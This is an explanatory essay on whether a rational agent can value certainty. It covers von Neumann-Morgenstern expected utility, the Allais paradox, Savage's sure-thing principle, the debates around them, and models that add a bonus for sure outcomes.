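# Can a rational agent value certainty itself? Sure gains, regret and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theory of utility

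## What does a sure thing count for in expected utility theory?

Expected utility theory is the standard account in economics and philosophy of how a rational agent chooses when it does not know what its choice will bring. For each option, the agent assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible result, multiplies it by the probability of that result and adds up the products. It then chooses the option with the highest total. The idea is older, but the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern form in 1944, when they derived it from a few conditions on preference. The theory adds no value for certainty itself, so an option with only one possible result gets just the utility of that result.

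That is hard to square with how many people choose. The French economist Maurice Allais brought out the difficulty in 1953 with two pairs of options. The first pair is:

- A: $1 million for sure.
- B: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

The second pair is:

- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

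Before reading on, choose one option from each pair.

Most people choose A and D, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), and that combination is the Allais pattern. When a million is guaranteed, accepting even a 1% chance of getting nothing looks foolish. Between C and D, the likely result is nothing either way, so it seems reasonable to give up one percentage point of probability for a prize five times as large. A closely related reversal, the common ratio effect, appeared in 78% of 143 studies in a survey cited by *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026). Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, emphasises that Allais meant the example as an argument about "the rational man", and so as an objection to the theory as a standard of rationality rather than a record of human mistakes.

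### Lotteries and the four axioms

An outcome is what the agent ends up with. How much its description may include is contentious, but for now an outcome is something such as a sum of money or a holiday. A lottery is a list of outcomes, each with a probability, where the probabilities add up to 1. The prizes of a lottery may themselves be lotteries, and the theory treats such a nested lottery as equal to the simple lottery you get by multiplying the probabilities through. For example, a ticket that pays only if two fair coins both land heads is equal to a ticket with a 25% chance of paying.

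Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, in its usual modern form, places four conditions on an agent's preferences among lotteries. The holidays in the examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), whose imagined traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam.

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. The traveller can rank a week in Bangkok against a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam, even if the ranking is a tie.
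- Transitivity: an agent that likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N. Cardiff beats Bangkok and Bangkok beats Amsterdam, so Cardiff beats Amsterdam.
- Independence: a preference between two lotteries survives when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. If the traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, then "heads Bangkok, tails stay at home" beats "heads Amsterdam, tails stay at home".
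- Continuity: if M ranks between L and N, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between M and a lottery with chance p of L and otherwise N. Some mixture of Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good as Bangkok.

All four axioms have critics. It is not obvious that an agent must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching sixty, which is the encyclopedia's example against completeness. Continuity seems to imply that one would accept some chance of death for $10. Many people say they would not, though the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 note, which carries a small risk of death.

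Independence is the axiom that matters for the question of certainty. *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*, a page on the history of economic thought site HET Website, notes that the 1944 text did not state this axiom explicitly, and traces the usual list of axioms to a 1967 paper by N. E. Jensen. The same page offers a natural way to read independence, as a lottery in two stages. Suppose a first draw sends the agent to N with some fixed probability, and otherwise to either L or M, whichever it has picked. The pick matters only if the draw does not lead to N, and in that case the choice is just between L and M.

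### From preferences to numbers

The theorem runs as follows. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving a number to every outcome, such that the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M exactly when the expected utility of L is at least that of M. For a lottery giving outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the expected utility is

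EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ).

To construct u, we give the best outcome utility 1 and the worst utility 0. For any outcome in between, we find the lottery over the best and the worst that the agent considers exactly as good as having that outcome for sure. Continuity guarantees that there is one. The outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. If the traveller is indifferent between a guaranteed week in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4.

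These numbers come from comparisons with sure outcomes, but they can also be used to rank lotteries. Suppose the traveller faces an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam. By independence, the traveller will not mind if the Bangkok prize is replaced with its equivalent, a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The result is a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam. The chance of Cardiff equals the expected utility of the original lottery, since ½ · ¾ + ½ · 0 = 3/8. Every lottery can be reduced in this way to some chance of the best outcome against the worst, and that chance is its expected utility. Independence also implies that a larger chance of the best outcome is better. So an agent that obeys the axioms ranks lotteries by expected utility, even if it never calculates it.

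The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends was arbitrary. If we had assigned 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff, Bangkok would have received 4, and the new numbers (four times the old, plus one) would describe the same preferences. Similarly, multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit without changing the temperature being measured. Once we choose the zero and the unit, however, every utility is fixed. Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on every admissible scale, because the agent's willingness to gamble determines its position.

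It follows that the utility of an outcome is derived from the agent's preferences over lotteries, and is not a stock of pleasure that the agent consults before choosing. The HET Website contrasts this with Bernoulli's older theory. Philosophers still disagree about whether the resulting numbers measure something real, such as strength of desire, or merely summarise choices, but the theorem holds in either case.

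The proof does need one assumption that bears directly on certainty. The essay *VNM expected utility theory*, published on the forum LessWrong, points out that the probabilities must come from a source of randomness that doesn't matter to the agent. If the agent enjoys or dreads the spin of a roulette wheel, for example, the proof fails when that wheel supplies the probabilities.

### A sure prospect is a lottery with probability 1

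Expected utility theory treats a sure thing as a lottery that gives a single outcome with probability 1, so its expected utility is 1 · u(x), or just u(x). Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, uses the customary term "degenerate" lottery for it. Abram Demski, in an article for the Alignment Forum, instead builds gambles up step by step, counting a bare outcome as the simplest gamble. On either definition, sure and risky options are on the same scale, with no jump in value at certainty. Raising the chance of a prize from 99% to 100% adds one hundredth of the utility difference between winning and losing, the same as raising it from 10% to 11%.

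Sure prospects have one special role, as the standard for measuring utilities, and this shows what would go wrong if an agent valued certainty itself. Suppose the traveller would swap a 50% chance of Bangkok for a 37.5% chance of Cardiff (with Amsterdam otherwise in both cases), which fits a utility of 0.75 for Bangkok, but would not give up a *guaranteed* Bangkok until the chance of Cardiff reached 85%. The measuring procedure would then record u(Bangkok) = 0.85. The theory would use that figure in every lottery containing Bangkok, including those in which nothing is guaranteed, and would wrongly predict that the traveller would need a 42.5% chance of Cardiff to give up the 50% chance of Bangkok. The independence axiom rules out such preferences.

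### Risk aversion without a value for certainty

None of this obliges an agent to gamble whenever the average payout is favourable, because the utility function can represent caution.

*Risk*, a textbook chapter on decision theory, gives an example. A lottery pays £1,000 with probability 20% and nothing with probability 80%, so its average payout is £200. A cautious agent might still prefer £100 for sure. Let the utilities be 0 for nothing, 1 for £100 and 4 for £1,000. The chance of winning £1,000 then contributes 0.2 · 4 = 0.8 and the chance of nothing contributes 0. The lottery's total of 0.8 falls short of the 1 unit that a sure £100 brings, so the agent takes the £100. The lottery ranks lower because the first £100 adds 1 unit of utility while the next £900 adds only 3. The graph of a utility function like this gets flatter as the amount of money increases. Economists call the function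 concave, and they equate risk aversion with concavity.

This works well as a way to record preferences, but *Risk* and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rival theories both say that it is a little strange as psychology. Suppose two coffee drinkers would each rather have one cup than a coin toss between two cups and none. One can't stand more than a single cup, while the other would enjoy the second cup as much as the first but doesn't like to risk going without. Expected utility theory has to give both the same concave function, although only the first drinker values the second cup less.

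The declining value of extra money can also explain only so much caution. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that an expected utility maximiser who would turn down an even bet to lose $100 or win $110 at any level of wealth must also turn down an even bet to lose $1,000 or win any sum, however large. Hardly anyone is that cautious about large bets, but refusing the small one seems quite ordinary. So at least some everyday caution about modest sums comes from something other than the declining value of extra money.

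### Why no utility function over money fits the Allais pattern

A concave function can explain why someone takes A over B. It can explain why someone takes D over C too, if the bend is gentle enough. It cannot do both at once. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million, and suppose an agent prefers A to B and D to C:

A over B: u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.89·u(1) + 0.01·u(0), hence 0.11·u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0).

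D over C: 0.10·u(5) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(1) + 0.89·u(0), hence 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(1).

The two conclusions contradict each other. The derivation requires no assumptions about u, so the contradiction holds however sharply u bends and however bad the agent finds getting nothing.

The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so let u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, which leaves only u(5) to vary. B has a higher expected utility than A when u(5) is above 1.1, and D has a higher expected utility than C under the same condition. Someone for whom five million is worth 1.5 therefore chooses B and D, while someone with much less use for the extra four million, say u(5) = 1.05, chooses A and C. Greater caution lowers u(5), which affects both choices in the same way, so no value of u(5) makes someone prefer A to B and also D to C.

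The conflict with independence is just as direct. Let G be a lottery with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Option A combines an 11% chance of $1 million with an 89% chance of $1 million, and B combines an 11% chance of G with the same 89% chance of $1 million. C and D are A and B with that 89% chance of $1 million replaced by an 89% chance of nothing. Under independence, the shared 89% cannot affect either choice, so both depend only on whether the agent prefers $1 million or G.

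In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage developed a version of the theory for agents who are not given probabilities. In his version, an option assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and the agent's preferences reveal its utilities and degrees of belief. The sure-thing principle, his counterpart of independence, is that states in which two options give the same outcome should not affect the choice between them. We can put the Allais options in this form by using a random draw from an urn of 100 numbered balls.

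| Option | Ball 1 | Balls 2–11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

In the last column A matches B, and C matches D. Cover that column and the top half of the table is identical to the bottom half. An agent that follows the sure-thing principle must therefore choose A and C, or B and D, or be indifferent both times. (The name is a trap for this subject. Savage's "sure thing" is a preference that holds however a question about the world turns out, and it has nothing to do with a fondness for sure prospects.)

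The pattern also appears when the sums are not life-changing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory gives a version in which the sure prize is $2,400 and the gamble offers a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The gamble is worth $9 more on average. Many people who choose the sure prize switch to the gamble when a 66% chance of $2,400 is removed from both options, even though the gamble's average advantage is still $9.

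### Four things that "valuing certainty" can mean

Someone who takes A and D will probably explain the first choice by saying that a sure million is worth having because it is sure. That remark could express several different theories, and much of the disagreement about the Allais pattern comes from confusing them. They are easiest to tell apart if we set the utility of nothing at 0, of $1 million at 1 and of $5 million at 1.5.

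| What certainty contributes | A | B | C | D | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a curved utility function | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.11 | 0.15 | B, D |
| A bonus of 0.05 for any riskless option | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.11 | 0.15 | A, D |
| Peace of mind, worth 0.05, as part of what A gives | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.11 | 0.15 | A, D |
| A rule that squares the chance of doing at least so well | 1.00 | 0.985 | 0.012 | 0.015 | A, D |

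An agent with a concave utility function prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same expected payoff only because extra money matters less the more the agent has. If outcomes are described purely as money, this is the only sense of valuing certainty that fits the axioms, and it cannot produce the Allais pattern.

A certainty bonus is extra value that an option has as a whole because it carries no risk. Economists discuss it as the "utility of gambling", and von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that their axioms leave it out. The bonus applies at probability 1 but not at 0.99, so it raises A above B and does not affect C or D.

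Peace of mind gives the same four totals, but here the extra value belongs to the outcome. The agent who takes A ends up with a million and peace of mind, which is a different outcome from a million won in a draw. One could equally lower the value of the worst result in B by describing it as "nothing, having turned down a sure million" instead of "nothing". Either redescription removes the contradiction, because the algebra above assumed that "$1 million" and "nothing" meant the same thing wherever they occurred. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows formally that the Allais pattern violates independence when outcomes record only what the agent receives, but need not violate it when they also record what the other options would have given.

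The fourth row keeps the money and its utilities the same but changes how the agent combines them. In option B, the chance of getting at least $1 million is 0.99, which the rule squares to 0.9801. The chance of getting the extra half unit of utility from $5 million is 0.10, which becomes 0.01. The total is 0.9801 + 0.01 · 0.5, or about 0.985, slightly less than the total for A. Squaring lowers 0.99 by nearly one percentage point but leaves 1 unchanged, so only a guarantee keeps its full weight. The best-known theory of this kind offered as an account of rational choice is the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, from 2013.

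Three of the four rows yield A and D, so we can't tell from the Allais choices alone which of the three an agent is following. The bonus and the squared chances violate independence over sums of money, whereas peace of mind keeps the axiom but adds to the list of outcomes.

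## Why should only outcomes count?

If rationality requires independence, then an agent that uses a certainty bonus, or squares its chances, is irrational. But it isn't obvious why anyone should obey this axiom. We expect people's preferences between ordinary goods to depend on what else they have, and we don't consider that irrational. Someone with bare feet may prefer a hat to a left shoe, but prefer the left shoe if a right shoe comes with either. Economists call the two shoes complements, because each is worth more to a person who has the other.

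Fishburn and Wakker show in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* that the sure-thing principle is mathematically the same as a condition on baskets of goods, under which a preference between two baskets never depends on the items they have in common. Replacing the goods with results in different states of the world turns the condition on baskets into the sure-thing principle. The condition is false for shoes, because the value of a left shoe depends on having the right one, so anyone who defends it for lotteries has to explain why prizes are different.

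### Prizes that exclude one another

The economist Paul Samuelson gave the best-known answer. He disliked von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory at first, but Savage won him over by letter in 1950, initially with an argument about losing bets that is related to the money pump. That summer Samuelson found an argument he thought was better. In *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom*, Samuelson (1952) attributed his conversion to "much brooding over the magic words 'mutually-exclusive'". Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already noted that mutually exclusive alternatives cannot be complements, but they had not based an axiom on this.

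The argument uses the two-stage picture of independence from the previous section. Suppose you prefer lottery L to lottery M, and must choose between two larger lotteries. Both have the same chance of giving you N, but if N does not come up, one gives you L and the other gives you M. Your choice therefore matters only if N does not come up. A right shoe makes a left one more useful because you can have both, but you never get N together with L or M, so N cannot make either of them better or worse. You should therefore prefer the larger lottery that contains L.

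HET Website's *The Early Debates* illustrates the point with two travel agencies, one offering a better chance of a ticket to Paris and the other a better chance of a ticket to London. Suppose both add a chance that the customer will receive London theatre vouchers instead of a plane ticket. Someone who prefers Paris still has no reason to change agency, because the vouchers never come with a ticket to London. If they came in addition to the ticket, they would be a good reason to switch to London.

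The argument works only when the prizes exclude one another, and a careless description of a lottery can hide that they don't. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, considers a person who would rather live on army rations than eat caviar at every meal. Under the sure-thing principle, this person should also prefer the rations to a lottery with a 9/10 chance of rations and a 1/10 chance of caviar. That seems right if a single draw fixes the diet for a year. But if there is a fresh draw before each meal, the person may well prefer the lottery, since caviar now and then is a treat. Savage replies that these are two different lotteries. The prizes in the second are whole years of meals, nearly all of which mix the two foods. Independence allows caviar and rations to complement each other within a prize.

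### Chances that the agent holds together

Samuelson presented his argument at a conference on risk in Paris, hosted by France's national research centre from 12 to 17 May 1952. Mongin, who has studied the proceedings in detail, reports that most of the Americans defended expected utility, with support from the Italian Bruno de Finetti. The opposition consisted mainly of Allais and two other Frenchmen, Pierre Massé and Georges Morlat, all three trained as economic engineers. Samuelson said that the theory was "rather insignificant" as an explanation of real behaviour and defended it as a standard for rational choice. Allais welcomed this because he wanted to discuss whether rational people must follow the theory.

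He replied that Samuelson was looking at the choice from the wrong moment. Samuelson imagines that part of the draw has already happened, and asks what the agent would then want. But when the agent chooses, no part of the draw has happened, and the agent holds all its chances at once, even though it can win only one of the prizes.

Chances might therefore be complements even if prizes can't be. In the Allais problem, each gamble adds a 1% chance of nothing compared with the safer option. In B, that 1% is the only way to miss a fortune, while in D it raises to 90% an 89% chance of nothing that the agent would face anyway. Allais held that an agent may reasonably weigh the same 1% differently in the two settings.

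I don't think Samuelson's argument rules this out, at least not by pointing to mutual exclusion. HET Website notes that the independence axiom excludes complementarity between lotteries, but not between outcomes. Mutual exclusion is a fact about outcomes, so getting from it to the axiom requires a further premise, that a lottery's value comes only from what each prize contributes separately, given its probability. Allais denied this premise.

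There are still good reasons to accept the premise. Once the draw is over, the agent has only one prize, so a concern for how the possibilities were spread out looks like a concern for something that never happens to the agent. If the lost possibilities still affect the agent, through regret for example, that effect may belong in the description of the outcome. Allais's separation of the two moments also has an awkward consequence. Someone who chooses D and then learns that the ball is one of the first eleven may wish to have the guaranteed million that C would give. Money-pump arguments exploit this sort of change of mind. Samuelson has not proved that a rational person must ignore the spread of possibilities, but a person who cares about it has to explain why that concern should count before the draw and stop counting partway through it.

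Allais's argument from complementarity also reaches beyond certainty. Morlat brought this out at the conference with an example that is rather less cheerful than a choice between fortunes:

| Option | Guillotine | 1,000 francs | 2,000 francs | 1,000,000 francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, safer | 1% | 49% | 50% | – |
| First pair, riskier | 2% | 48% | – | 50% |
| Second pair, safer | 49% | 1% | 50% | – |
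| Second pair, riskier | 50% | – | – | 50% |

In each pair, the riskier option adds one percentage point to the chance of death and replaces a 50% chance of 2,000 francs with a 50% chance of a million. The second pair is the same as the first, except that a 48% chance of the guillotine replaces a 48% chance of 1,000 francs in both options. According to Morlat, many apparently reasonable men took the safer option in the first pair and the riskier one in the second, because a 49% risk of death and a 50% risk seem so similar. This violates independence, but a bonus for riskless options can't explain it, because none of the four options is certain.

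The similarity is less clearly a good reason. In both pairs, one more person will die for every hundred who switch to the riskier option. Perhaps the men Morlat asked had stopped noticing one death among so many. Savage explained his own answers to Allais in roughly the same way.

### How Savage changed his mind

Savage had come to Paris with a draft of his axioms. During a lunch break, Allais gave him two choices of the kind now named after Allais, and Savage picked the equivalents of A and D, contradicting his own theory. He reported this in his book and added that he still felt drawn to the same answers. The prizes in the book's version are $500,000 and $2.5 million.

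He nevertheless gave one of them up because of the sure-thing principle, which he introduced with an example. A businessman is thinking of buying a property, and its value may depend on the next presidential election. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win. It seems clear that he should buy, even though he doesn't know who will win. Savage knew of hardly any other principle of decision that people accept so readily.

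Savage applied the same reasoning to Allais's problem by imagining a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets, arranged like the table of balls in the previous section. He set aside tickets 12 to 100, where his choice made no difference. On the other eleven, both pairs offer the same choice, between $500,000 outright and a ten-in-eleven chance of $2.5 million. Savage preferred the $500,000, so he kept his first answer, A, and changed his second to C.

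Savage wrote that he had "corrected an error", and illustrated the kind of error with a man buying a car for $2,134.56. Adding a radio would bring the price to $2,228.41, and the difference seems trifling compared with such sums. But the man then realizes that if he already owned the car, he would certainly not pay $93.85 for a radio. Similarly, one percentage point looks trifling compared with 89, though Savage would not ignore it on its own.

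I find the example less helpful than it first appears. In both cases the car buyer ends up with the car and either the radio or $93.85. He faces the same choice twice, so his two answers conflict. The two Allais pairs contain four different lotteries. They become the same choice only if we set aside tickets 12 to 100, and whether we may do that is the point in dispute.

The example also doesn't establish which answer to change. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, observe that Savage never explains why one comparison is the correct one. People may pay too little attention to a percentage point when it is added to 89, or too much when it stands alone. In the second case, the remedy would be to choose B and D. Savage settled this by consulting what he called his "purely personal taste".

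### A mistake, or a different picture?

There is a more technical complaint about Savage's table. Allais specified only the probabilities, and many arrangements of balls fit them. In 1972 the economist Ole Hagen pointed out that Savage had picked a convenient one. Suppose we leave A, B and C as they were, but move D's ten winning balls to the end:

| Option | Ball 1 | Balls 2–11 | Balls 12–90 | Balls 91–100 |
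|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing | nothing |
| D | nothing | nothing | nothing | $5 million |

D still gives a 10% chance of $5 million. But C and D now pay the same amount only on balls 12 to 90, so covering that column no longer leaves two identical problems. Mongin endorses Hagen's objection and calls Savage's reasoning specious.

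I think that verdict is too harsh. Hagen's arrangement helps a defender of the Allais pattern only if it matters which balls carry the prizes. It might matter to someone who expects to regret a missed prize, since regret depends on what the other option would have paid on the same ball. But anyone who cares only about the prizes and their probabilities must be indifferent between Hagen's version of D and Savage's, so they can't answer Savage by switching to Hagen's arrangement. Fishburn and Wakker prove more generally that if options with the same probabilities of the same prizes are always equally good, then the sure-thing principle and independence are equivalent under the usual technical conditions. Allais himself described his options by their probabilities alone, so he has to reject the sure-thing principle itself.

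Dietrich and colleagues raise a deeper doubt by reconstructing Savage's change of mind step by step. When he first saw the options as lists of probabilities, he preferred D to C. When he later looked at the table, he preferred C on the assumption that the ball was one of the first eleven, and was indifferent on the assumption that it was any other. He reasoned from these two attitudes to an overall preference for C. This contradicted his earlier preference for D, which then gave way.

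No step in this sequence corrects a false belief, since the original lists stated every prize and probability and Savage had not misread them. Another person could agree with each step up to the contradiction and then lose the preference for C instead. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that Savage endorsed one way of presenting the problem, which is hardly surprising, since his whole theory consists of tables of states and results.

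The table also shows that, however we present the problem, nobody can consistently hold that only probabilities and prizes matter, accept the sure-thing principle and choose A and D. Savage accepted the principle before he met Allais, so by his own standards at least one of his answers had to change. For someone who rejects the principle, the table reveals no mistake in those choices. Some people also see such a table and still choose as Allais expected. In 1968 the decision researcher Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business people a version based on an urn of a hundred balls, and about 40% of them initially made the Allais choices, as Mongin reports.

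### The prudent person

Allais's other argument is simpler, and he relied on it more. A very prudent person who can have a large gain for certain will take it. If no option offers such a guarantee, the same person may be bolder and go by the average payout, which is $110,000 for C and $500,000 for D. In *A Million for Sure*, Szpiro calls this a "preference for security in the neighbourhood of certainty". It differs from the caution that economists represent with a concave utility function, which applies to C and D as well.

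Savage, answering a different objection, made a remark that creates a difficulty for this argument. He pointed out that a cash prize is itself much like a lottery ticket, because nobody knows what will become of the person who receives it. A sure million guarantees a bank balance, but not health, a happy marriage or even that the money will last. Anyone who gives special weight to what is settled, on grounds of prudence, has to specify which things need to be settled and how certain the rest of life must be. The prudent person can reply that a guaranteed fortune is still valuable, but then the line between A and B is less sharp than the words "certain" and "uncertain" suggest.

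Even if prudence is a genuine reason for choosing A and D, it doesn't follow that the choices are rational. Mongin explains how Allais tried to show that they are. Allais began by asking what rationality requires in the abstract, and listed only three conditions. The agent must be able to order its options, use objective probabilities where they exist, and respect stochastic dominance, so that replacing a possible prize with a better one never makes a lottery worse. The Allais pattern meets all three. Independence is a stronger demand, and Allais saw no reason to include it.

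Defenders of expected utility could fairly reply that this definition merely leaves out what Allais disliked. He therefore proposed a second approach, which he called the "experimental definition of rationality" and which involves observing the choices of people we have independent grounds to consider rational. The Allais problem was part of this approach and was meant to show what a careful person who understood probability would do.

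Allais never quite said what he meant by a rational person. Mongin takes him to mean someone who reflects fully, fits particular choices to general rules of conduct and is prepared to answer for those rules. "Take a large guaranteed gain, and otherwise go for the best average" could be such a rule. For a person who lives by it, prudence is the actual reason for choosing A and D, rather than just an excuse offered afterwards.

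This is an attractive account of what it is to choose for reasons, but I doubt that it is enough on its own, because people can be reflective and consistent in following a bad rule. Mongin also distinguishes the claim that a rational person may violate expected utility theory from the stronger claim that in some circumstances a rational person must. Allais tended to run the two together. The stronger claim requires that the person's rules permit only the Allais choices, and Allais's own evidence does not show this. In 1952 he sent a questionnaire to selected correspondents and gave a shorter version to members of his Paris seminar. When he published some of the results in 1979, only 46% of the 101 sets of answers violated expected utility theory on the Allais problem.

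A better test would ask people to reconsider their choices, as Savage did, after hearing the arguments. He accepted that anyone who still held the two preferences "after thorough deliberation" would have to abandon or modify the sure-thing principle. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried this with 29 people, and 59% made the Allais choices at first. Those who did then read a defence of Savage's position by a fictional Dr S, while the others read a case for Allais by a fictional Dr A. Most people in both groups kept their original answers. Dietrich and colleagues note that Dr A was slightly more persuasive, though the sample was far too small to establish a difference.

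The results also depended on the order of the tasks. When Slovic and Tversky asked a new group to rate the arguments before choosing, the ratings tended to favour Allais, but the choices clearly followed expected utility theory. MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson found a similar mismatch in 1979, when they asked 19 people to rate general rules of choice from 0 to 10. Ten of them had followed expected utility theory throughout a set of Allais-type problems, yet on average those ten rated a rule of preferring certainty higher than the rules they had followed.

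## What happens if certainty gets its own term in the formula?

The most direct way to accommodate the prudent person Allais defended is to keep the expected utility formula for gambles and add a bonus for sure options. Economists discussed this idea long before anyone put it in a formula, usually as a pleasure or displeasure in taking risks. Alfred Marshall complained in 1890 that the pleasures of gambling were "likely to engender a restless, feverish character". Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker (2004) write in *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered* that economists before 1944 saw the utility of gambling as the main reason people might depart from expected utility.

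### The remark on page 28

After listing their axioms, von Neumann and Morgenstern asked whether a person might get some utility, positive or negative, from the mere act of "taking a chance", and whether their use of expectations had eliminated it. They answered that a "specific utility of gambling" cannot be "formulated free of contradiction on this level". In a footnote, they added that anyone who has seriously tried to axiomatize the idea will probably agree.

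Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not spell out the contradiction. One reading starts from their previous sentence, which says that they have practically defined utility as the thing for which calculating expectations is legitimate. If an agent who loves risk obeys the axioms, the shape of its utility function already reflects that love, and a separate term would count it twice. If the agent breaks the axioms, it has no such utility function to add a term to.

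Another reading concerns nested lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought the axiom that came closest to excluding a utility of gambling was the one that equates a nested lottery with the simple lottery with the same final chances. Someone who enjoys tossing coins may prefer two tosses to a single draw with the same chance of winning, which violates the axiom. Elsewhere in the book they suggested giving up that axiom to allow for this pleasure. But Allais's problem arises with only one draw, so nested lotteries cannot be the whole difficulty with a bonus for certainty.

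Diecidue and colleagues offer a third reading, which they call a speculation, that von Neumann and Morgenstern may have foreseen that an agent with a separate term for certainty would sometimes choose a plainly worse option. Nothing in the passage confirms this, but Diecidue and colleagues prove that such an agent would sometimes choose this way.

Von Neumann-Morgenstern theory disregards the utility of the act of gambling. In Harsanyi's view, set out in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare* (1987), people had often misinterpreted utility functions because they paid too little attention to this. *A Process Approach to the Utility for Gambling* (Le Menestrel, 2001) reports that Harsanyi returned to the point in 1993, arguing that expected utility covers only attitudes to outcomes, whereas a taste for gambling is an attitude to the process that leads to them. Real choices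 can reflect both, so anyone who wants to measure one has to separate it from the other.

### Sailors, students and a few cents

Royden, Suppes and Walsh knew of no earlier systematic attempt to measure the utility of gambling when they published *A Model for the Experimental Measurement of the Utility of Gambling* (1959). They recruited eight sailors from a Californian air base and eight Stanford undergraduates, and gave each $2 to play with. Players typically chose between a sure sum and a gamble, settled by a die, that gave an even chance of two other small sums. The experimenters varied the sure sum until the player was indifferent, then subtracted the gamble's average payout from it to get the utility of gambling. Suppose a player was indifferent between 6 cents for sure and an even chance of winning 40 cents or losing 20. The gamble pays 10 cents on average, so its utility of gambling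 for this player was minus 4 cents.

After 27 such measurements per player, the experimenters tried to predict other choices by adding the estimated utility of gambling to the average payout. This predicted the sailors' choices better than the average payout alone did, but the students' choices slightly worse, even after the experimenters excluded three students who always chose the higher average. Nobody disliked every gamble, and only two players, both students, liked every one. One sailor was indifferent between losing 2 cents for sure and an even chance of winning 4 cents or losing $5.

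Royden and colleagues acknowledged a flaw in this method and credited the economist Jacob Marschak with pointing it out. Anyone who maximises expected utility will also seem to have a utility of gambling by this measure. A player with a concave utility function will swap a gamble for a sure amount below its average payout. This is ordinary risk aversion, and it could fully explain the minus 4 cents. A curved utility function also predicted the sailors' choices better than the gambling term did. Isolating a value for certainty requires measuring the curve using only risky options, then checking whether players favour sure options more than the curve implies.

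### Two utility functions

A formal theory took another two decades. Fishburn (1980), in *A Simple Model for the Utility of Gambling*, added a utility of gambling to a gamble's expected utility whenever the alternative was certain. Schmidt (1998), in *A measurement of the certainty effect*, independently developed a version that adds the extra value to the sure option, and Diecidue and colleagues extended it to outcomes of any kind.

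The extra term needs some restriction, or it explains nothing. If it may depend on both the sure outcome and the gamble, a theorist can set it, case by case, to whatever tips the balance towards the option that the agent chose. Such a theory fits every possible set of choices. Diecidue and colleagues therefore let the term depend only on the sure outcome, which gives a model with two utility functions:

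value of a risky lottery = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

value of a sure outcome x = v(x)

The certainty bonus is the difference v(x) − u(x). It is positive for someone who dislikes gambling and negative for someone who enjoys it.

This model fits the traveller who valued a week in Bangkok more when it was guaranteed, with u(Bangkok) = 0.75, v(Bangkok) = 0.85 and a bonus of 0.10.

Completeness and transitivity are unchanged. Independence now applies only when all the lotteries involved are risky, and continuity needs some technical changes to match. Diecidue and colleagues prove that an agent satisfies these conditions if and only if two functions u and v describe its preferences as shown above. The weaker independence axiom still applies to lotteries such as B, C and D, but it no longer links the choice between A and B to the choice between C and D, because A is not risky.

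To show that the model can produce the Allais pattern, Diecidue and colleagues imagine an agent with $10,000 in the bank. A sure gain of x dollars has the value

v(x) = ln(x + 10,000) − ln(10,000),

where ln is the natural logarithm, so each further dollar adds less than the one before. Inside a gamble, every gain loses 5% of its value: u(x) = 0.95·v(x). That makes v($1 million) about 4.62, u($1 million) about 4.38 and u($5 million) about 5.91.

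| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | v($1 million) | 4.62 |
| B | 0.89 · 4.38 + 0.10 · 5.91 | 4.49 |
| C | 0.11 · 4.38 | 0.48 |
| D | 0.10 · 5.91 | 0.59 |

The agent chooses A and D. Without the bonus, A would be worth 4.38 and the agent would choose B. With this logarithmic function, any reduction of more than about 2.4% gives the same choices as the 5% reduction.

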